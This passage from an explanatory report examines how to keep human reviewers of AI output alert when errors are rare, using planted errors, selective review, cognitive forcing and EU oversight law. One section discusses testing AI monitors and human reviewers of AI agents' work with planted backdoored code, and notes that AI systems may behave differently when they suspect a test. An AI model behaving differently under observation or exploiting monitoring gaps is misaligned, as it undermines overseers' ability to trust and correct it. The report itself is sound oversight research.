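| 90% to 80% | about 200 | 100 |
| 80% to 70% | about 290 | 145 |

With these figures, the hospital has an 80% chance of detecting the fall if the seeds are equally hard in both periods. It could notice a large decline in one radiologist between winter and summer, but it would need most of a year to establish a fall of ten percentage points. Ten radiologists together would review 80 seeds in four days, so seeding is much better for monitoring a department than for judging its members.

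The hospital should also mix in drafts that specialists have confirmed as correct and record how many she rejects, to measure her false-alarm rate.

A seed is a deliberate mistake in a medical report, so the hospital must make sure that nobody ever acts on it. The airport procedure, in which the screener looks at the bag again, is a good model:

1. The software saves the AI's original draft and plants one error in a copy. The radiologist receives only the copy.
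2. The software lists the copy in a register that she can't see, and blocks it from the patient's record and from other doctors.
3. As soon as she approves or rejects the copy, the software tells her about the planted error and points it out.
4. The software deletes the copy and gives her the original. She reviews it as a new draft, because the AI may have made a mistake of its own.
5. Each evening, someone else checks that the software has withdrawn every error in the register.

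If the software crashes or the reviewer goes home without finishing a case, the copy with the planted error must stay blocked. The hospital should leave urgent scans out of the scheme, since even a short delay could hurt a patient. A software company could likewise plant errors only in copies of code that its systems can't merge into the product.

Old cases with a known diagnosis are safer still, because no patient is waiting for the result. They work like the stored images of whole suitcases and have the same limitation. A radiologist who can see the hospital's patient list or call the referring doctor may notice that a case doesn't belong there.

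### What could go wrong with the seeds

Planted errors may not look like the ones an AI makes. This problem has already come up in tests of AI systems that review scientific papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers planted ten errors in each of ten experimental psychology papers. The first errors were too basic, and the AI systems found them easily. To make better ones, the researchers had to delete text as well as insert mistakes.

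Omissions matter most for the radiologist too. The hospital could create one by deleting a correctly reported nodule from a draft. But the AI found that nodule, so it may be easier to see than the ones the AI misses. The best errors to insert are probably real mistakes that were discovered later, such as a cancer that the draft left out and a biopsy found.

An AI developer could collect such mistakes systematically. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record which AI outputs people reviewed, what defects turned up afterwards, how serious the defects were and how long they took to find. A company could reuse those defects as seeds. It could also compare the share of seeds its reviewers catch with the share of real defects they caught in the original reviews.

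Specialists should check the inserted errors before reviewers see them. In *Tampered ML* (2026), which tested whether AI can find flaws in machine-learning experiments, human reviewers compared an original design with an altered one and chose the sounder. They then saw the inserted flaw and judged whether it was fair and consequential. Without this check, a hospital might judge a radiologist careless for ignoring an error that made no difference to the patient.

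Reviewers may also learn to recognise seeds by their appearance. Buser cites a study in which a third of the projected threat images looked unrealistic, so a screener could spot a badly merged picture without recognising the weapon. In a text, an odd phrase or a longer wait than usual for the draft might reveal the seed. The hospital could test for this by showing people the drafts without the X-rays. If they pick out the seeds more often than chance, something other than the medical error is revealing them. Buser also recommends replacing some images regularly, for instance 10% a year. Seeds for an AI that changes several times a year will probably need replacing more often.

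Experts are harder to test with seeds, because they may find nearly all the easy ones and still miss difficult real errors. Suppose the radiologist catches 98% of planted fractures in January and 97% in June, while her catch rate for faint nodules falls from 70% to 40%. If most seeds are fractures, her score will hardly change. A novice's score on the same seeds has more room to fall, so someone who compared the two carelessly would conclude that expertise had kept the radiologist alert. The cabin baggage scores had low reliability, which shows that employers learn little from seeds that everyone catches.

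The hospital can reduce this problem by grading the seeded errors and reporting results for each grade separately. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this for AI systems by planting subtle, clear and blatant errors in scientific papers. It put no more than a few errors in each altered copy and used unaltered copies to measure false alarms. Its stated limitations are that its mix of errors may not match the mix that occurs naturally, and that a subtle error in one category may be easier to catch than a subtle error in another.

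Seeds also take reviewers' time. In the earlier example, seeding helps the radiologist catch one more real error in 5,000 drafts, but she also reads 100 seeds and raises 260 extra false alarms. If each seed and each extra false alarm costs $5 to deal with, the additional catch costs about $1,800, not counting the work of making the seeds. Seeding is then barely worthwhile if a missed error costs $2,000, but well worthwhile if the error is a missed nodule that costs $200,000.

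At the lower price, and with only one draft in 1,000 wrong, reading every draft isn't worth the cost, even without seeds. Seeding would keep reviewers busy with unnecessary checks, and the hospital would do better to check a sample of drafts.

Reviewers may resent being tested in secret, especially if a manager can use the results against them. That would be reasonable, since 20 seeds are too few to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 90%. The hospital can tell reviewers about the scheme in advance, as Chen and Howe told their participants, and show each reviewer's results only to that reviewer. Buser mentions research suggesting that projected threats make screeners more motivated. People who rarely find anything in their work may welcome an occasional find.

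Telling reviewers about the seeds may change how they behave. If the radiologist reads carefully only because any draft might be a seed, that isn't a drawback, as long as she can't tell seeds from real drafts. Her score will be too high only if she can guess when a test is likely, for example because seeds arrive only during working hours but she also reads drafts at night.

### Should AI companies publish their results?

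AI companies face the same problem on a much larger scale, because AI agents now do much of their coding and research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates that human safety reviewers see less than 0.01% of this activity. Other AI systems monitor the rest. At Anthropic, the monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people review about 50 of them.

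Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies plant flaws throughout their agents' work, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and disclose the share that both the AI monitors and the human reviewers miss. They also want companies to plant flawed proposals for major decisions that only people may authorise, such as whether to deploy a new model, and to report how often people overrule those proposals. A US government centre for AI standards would develop the rules, and companies could report to the government, the public or both.

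Regulators already require similar tests in other fields. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts images of threats into airport baggage scans, and American clinical laboratories must process samples whose correct results only the examiners know, or face sanctions.

The share of flaws that escape all review is a good measure of a company's overall protection, but a poor measure of how alert its people are. Suppose one company's AI monitors catch 98% of the planted flaws and its people catch none of the rest. At another company, the monitors catch 90% and people catch 80% of the rest. In both, 2% of the flaws escape, but the first company has no working human check if its monitors fail. Companies should report the human catch rate separately, along with the number of planted flaws that reached a person. They should also repeat the test, because a single result can't show whether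 reviewers are becoming less alert.

Pistillo and colleagues caution that tests with planted failures probably overstate how much reviewers would catch in practice, because people and AI systems behave differently when they suspect a test. Apollo has planted failures in agents' work to test the AI monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report, nobody has run, or at least published, a comparable test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

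Nobody has published a test of whether inserting known errors keeps experts in any profession alert while they review AI output over months. The airport studies lasted for years, but the screeners judged the bags themselves instead of checking an AI's verdict. Evans and colleagues added known cancers to a clinic's work for nine months, but they were measuring the effect of rarity and had no comparison group without the added cases. Anthropic's test of dangerous commands involved an AI, but each person saw only one planted command.

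A hospital group could run the missing trial with radiologists and trainees who use the same AI. For six months, some people in each group, chosen at random, would get routine planted errors in 2% of their drafts, and the others would get none of these. Everyone would also get the same kinds of hard planted errors in the first week and again at the end. If the routine errors keep reviewers alert, the people who got them should lose less of their initial catch rate, with no large rise in false alarms. Comparing the radiologists and trainees who didn't get them would show whether the radiologists' catch rate falls more slowly.

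## What else protects checking when errors are rare?

An error in an AI's work gets past an overseer if she doesn't read the output, doesn't recognise the error, or recognises it and approves the output anyway. In the earlier formula, q is the share of outputs she reads and d is the share of errors in those outputs that she recognises. If a is the share of recognised errors that she acts on, she corrects q × d × a of all errors.

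An employer should find out where errors get through before paying for a remedy. Suppose the radiologist reads 20% of drafts closely, recognises 80% of the errors in them and acts on 90% of those, so that she corrects about 14% of all errors. Training her to recognise 90% of the errors in the drafts she reads closely would raise this to only 16%, while having her read half of the drafts closely would raise it to 36%.

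### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Selective review, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people judge the rest, also makes errors less rare among the cases people see. Suppose that 1,000 drafts contain ten errors, seven of them in the 200 drafts the AI is least certain about. If the radiologist reads only those 200, the error rate among the drafts she reads rises from 1% to 3.5%. If she catches 80% of those seven errors, she corrects 5.6 of the ten. Reading all 1,000 drafts would correct more errors only if her catch rate stayed above 56%.

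*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, updated August 2026) tested selective review with members of the US public. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and earned money for accuracy. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted these estimates so that, for example, about 70% of the statements given a 70% probability were true.

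In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's estimate of the chance that each was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%. They did not simply copy the AI, though they would have been more accurate if they had when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%. Their own judgment was more useful between those figures. When the estimate was 50%, and so favored neither answer, they were right 62% of the time.

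The researchers then tried several arrangements on 2,000 other people:

| Arrangement | Correct | Average time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People judge everything without the AI | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People judge everything and see the AI's figure | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest and see its figure | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
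| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without its figure | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

Selective review was slightly more accurate than the AI alone or people judging every case, and it more than halved people's work. Hiding the AI's figure from them made almost no difference. An employer could therefore have people judge the uncertain cases without seeing the AI's figure and lose little.

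These participants were not experts, and they saw the correct answer on a screen after every statement, which rarely happens at work. They gave the AI too little weight mainly because they were too confident in their own information, whereas radiologists in an earlier study did so because they distrusted the AI. Because of these differences, a hospital would have to find its own thresholds.

People can add less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with web access, the best arrangement would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but accuracy would rise only from 86.4% to 86.7%. If people judged every statement with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These estimates assume that people would respond to the new model's figures as they did to the old model's.

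The main weakness of selective review is that nobody reads the cases the AI gets wrong with high confidence. If the AI always gives high confidence that there is no nodule behind the collarbone, the radiologist will never see the drafts that miss one there. The hospital would also have to send her a random sample of the high-confidence cases.

Some designers let people see every case but withhold some of the AI's advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians diagnosing pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They worked alone, with all of an AI's predictions, or with the potentially harmful predictions withheld. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased missed diagnoses. The clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as a sign that the disease was absent,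 as mammogram readers sometimes do when nothing is marked.

A less accurate AI can even lead to better decisions. In a 2022 experiment with professional recruiters, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found that recruiters put in much less effort when their AI was more precise, and did better overall with a less precise one. Agarwal and colleagues did not find that a less accurate AI helped, because their participants' effort fell too little to cancel the benefit of better information.

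### Lighter loads and practice at dividing attention

Employers can also limit how much each person reviews. At airport checkpoints, catch rates fell during a session mainly when screeners were busy. This supports limiting workload more than shortening shifts, at least for professionals who search without an AI's verdict.

Giving checkers enough time to read carefully takes extra staff. A radiologist with three hours to check sixty drafts has three minutes for each. If a careful reading takes five minutes, she can finish 36, and the hospital must pay someone else to read the other 24 or let them wait.

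If overseers miss errors because they attend to other tasks, practice at dividing their attention might help. In variable-priority training, people practise several tasks together while the instructor keeps changing which one matters most. Metzger, Duley and colleagues tested this in a laboratory in 2000 with people supervising automation, and had some success in reducing complacency. The training is cheap, but there seems to be no evidence on whether it helps experts who review AI output or how long any benefit lasts.

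### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A radiologist who must record her own diagnosis before seeing the AI's can't approve a draft without opening the image. She also searches the image before reading in the draft that the lungs are clear. This requirement should raise both q and d.

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this procedure with eight practising radiologists who looked for prostate cancer on MRI scans. In the first study, each radiologist diagnosed 75 scans, saw the AI's prediction after each diagnosis and then made a final decision. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone reached 69.3%.

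The AI's diagnosis differed from each radiologist's on about 23 scans, and the radiologists changed theirs on fewer than five of these (20.4%). Their reluctance was fairly reasonable, since following the AI every time would have given them only about two more correct diagnoses out of 75.

At least a month later, the same radiologists read 100 scans, including 50 from the first study. They first saw a summary of their own accuracy, the AI's accuracy and their accuracy with its help. This time they saw the AI's prediction before making any diagnosis. They agreed with the AI slightly more often, but their accuracy on the 50 repeated scans did not differ significantly from before (64.7%, compared with 65.7%).

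Because Chen and colleagues changed the order and added the feedback at the same time, we can't tell what either did alone. The feedback might have helped, and seeing the AI's output first might have done harm. The AI was also wrong on about a quarter of the second set of scans, so nobody had a long run without AI errors.

On the repeated scans, the radiologists typically took 145 seconds when they judged first and 116 seconds when they saw the AI first. For someone who reads 100 scans a day, the extra 29 seconds add up to about 48 minutes.

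Pathologists behaved similarly in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They were reluctant to accept an AI's suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Clear cases of automation bias were fairly rare, at about 7%. Time pressure did not make them significantly more common, but it seemed to make them more severe.

Judging first does not help the overseer catch errors she would have made herself, and it may make her more confident in them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted an AI's recommendations more, and accepted them more readily, when the recommendations matched their own judgement. If the radiologist and the AI both overlook a nodule, their agreement will reassure her.

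She may also get careless about her first judgement once she has agreed with the AI 400 times. None of these studies lasted long enough to find out. But the hospital would have a record of her unaided diagnoses and could compare them with later biopsies to see whether they were becoming less accurate.

### Making people stop and think

Requiring people to make a judgement before they see the AI's answer is an example of cognitive forcing, which means interrupting a quick decision so that a person has to think about it. Doctors used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose before they had AI advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI.

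In one study, 199 people online had to look at pictures of meals and replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to ask for the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or choose an answer before seeing it.

These three obstacles worked about equally well. Together they reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. When the AI was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 27% of the time with an obstacle and 8% without one. But people without AI picked it 49% of the time, so the obstacles undid only about half the harm.

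Across all questions, accuracy was 57% with cognitive forcing and 56% without, which is not a significant difference. If forcing made people much more accurate when the AI was wrong but no more accurate overall, it probably made them less accurate when the AI was right. A rough calculation puts their accuracy when the AI was right at about 67% with forcing and 72% without. At those rates, if the AI were wrong on only one question in 100, overall accuracy would be about five percentage points lower with forcing. That difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that forcing helps when errors are rare.

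People also disliked the designs that made them think. Those who did worst when the AI was wrong trusted it most and were most willing to use it. On the complete task, which included choosing a good replacement, only people who enjoy mental effort clearly benefited from these designs.

Later results are mixed. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested partial explanations, which leave some of the reasoning for the user to complete. In its experiments, 264 people found shortest routes and 210 corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations worked better. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions an experiment with 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias in judging whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

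*AI Watchdog* also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A draft that marks the location of each reported nodule makes those nodules easier to check, but it doesn't make it easier to find nodules the draft missed.

Most of these tests used ordinary people in a single session. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which cognitive forcing improved clinicians' diagnoses more than teaching them about bias did, but those clinicians had no AI to rely on. A 30-second wait before each of 100 drafts would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day, and after a few weeks she might read her email during the waits.

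### A second reader who uses the same AI

Two readers catch more errors than one because each notices some that the other misses. They lose much of this advantage if they both trust the same system. Suppose each of two radiologists reads half of the drafts closely and catches 80% of the errors in that half. Either one alone catches 40% of all errors. If each chooses at random which drafts to read closely, together they catch 64%. But if both skim the same half because those drafts sound confident, they catch only 48%.

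Pairs of pilots likewise made about as many automation errors as pilots flying alone. A second reader may also relax because she knows a colleague has already approved the draft.

Chen and colleagues' results show that several readers can still help. In their first study, a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final diagnoses was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the AI. In the second study, where everyone saw the AI's answer first, the vote was right 75.0% of the time and the AI 76.0%. Judging before they saw the AI's answer may have kept the radiologists' mistakes more independent in the first study, but the AI was also harder to beat in the second because it did better on that set of scans.

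No hospital will pay eight radiologists to read every scan. Even two readers cost almost twice as much as one, so the second should add as much as possible. She could read the image without seeing the AI's draft, or use a different AI that makes different mistakes.

### Time and credit for overruling

An overseer who recognises an error may still approve it if correcting it is too much trouble. Trainee radiologists who had graded a breast image correctly still changed their recommendation to match an AI's incorrect one in about a fifth of cases. More training in reading images would not have fixed this.

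Time and rewards may matter more. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Elaine Duffus of the business software company Wolters Kluwer, who expects people rewarded for speed to defer to the AI. Patrick Hall of George Washington University describes a related pressure. If an AI prepared loan documents in three minutes and a person needed 11 hours to verify them, he says, the company would have a reason to leave the 11 hours out of its report.

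Paying people for correct answers may not be enough. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that researchers gave people an AI that was usually wrong on the questions they had to answer. Paying them for accuracy raised their share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, but people without the AI got 27% right. The radiologist's AI, by contrast, is rarely wrong, so she would earn nearly all of such a bonus by approving everything.

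A hospital shouldn't reward her for the number of drafts she rejects either, because she could earn more by rejecting good ones. It could instead ask a colleague to judge a sample of her objections without knowing how the cases turned out, and give her credit for reasonable ones even when the AI proved right. She would also need the authority to delay a report and enough time to examine it. With this arrangement, the hospital would lose some of the speed it bought the AI for, and there seems to be no controlled test of the arrangement on experts.

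Leigh Coney, a consultant whom American Banker also cites, suggests rotating reviews between teams, naming an "AI skeptic" each week and bringing in outside experts. These proposals are untested. Rotation would shorten the run without errors that each reviewer sees, but it would also give them less experience of where the AI tends to fail. New reviewers may still trust the AI from the start if colleagues have told them that it is always right.

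### Warnings and short lessons

Warning people that AI makes mistakes is the easiest measure, but in one study a short lesson did not reduce students' over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong answers. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 students in their last year at Estonian high schools. Half spent about four minutes reading a text about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it well. The others read only a brief introduction. All of them then solved eight maths puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong.

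| | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Read the lesson | 48.7% | 36.8% |
| Read the introduction only | 55.9% | 19.1% |

The fall in wrong answers accepted was small enough to be chance, but the rise in correct answers rejected was statistically significant. In signal detection terms, the lesson lowered the students' criterion from about 0.5 to 0.15, which means they became more suspicious. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones, was about 0.4 with the lesson and 0.7 without it. There is no sign that the lesson improved their judgment, though there were too few students to conclude that it did harm.

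Other lessons have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short warning that an AI does worse on unfamiliar data reduced overreliance. They also cite a 2023 study in which a five-minute text helped. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), AI-literacy teaching improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. A specific warning about where an AI fails may be more useful than a general one, because people then know what to check.

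These tests involved lay participants, and the evidence on professionals is weaker. In a 2021 study by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose the treatment an AI recommended as those who said they were extremely familiar. This is only a correlation, and the familiar clinicians might have rejected good advice too. Physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained errors.

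An overseer's own experience can also weaken a warning. Airport screeners were told how common threats would be, but they adjusted fully only after they had seen it for themselves. If a radiologist reads a warning in January and has seen 400 good drafts by spring, those drafts give her reason to doubt it.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that covers many medical devices and systems for marking exams. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

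These duties do not yet apply to the radiologist's AI. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028. The original date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that mark exams, was 2 August 2026, and the Commission proposed delaying it until December 2027.

The radiologist would meet a competence requirement on her first day with the AI and after 400 good drafts, because her qualifications and knowledge would be the same even if she had stopped opening the images and her catch rate had fallen. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, judging by the evidence on warnings. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately, but both may trust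 the same system.

Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how people should stay competent when AI does the routine work. Other industries have stricter rules. To keep an active licence, an American nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An American airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

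Similar rules for radiologists might require them to read a certain number of scans without AI each month. The hospital would lose some time, but the radiologists would stay in practice. They could still skim the AI's drafts the rest of the time. To detect that, a regulator would have to ask hospitals to repeatedly measure what share of errors their radiologists catch while using the AI, for example by inserting known errors into the drafts.
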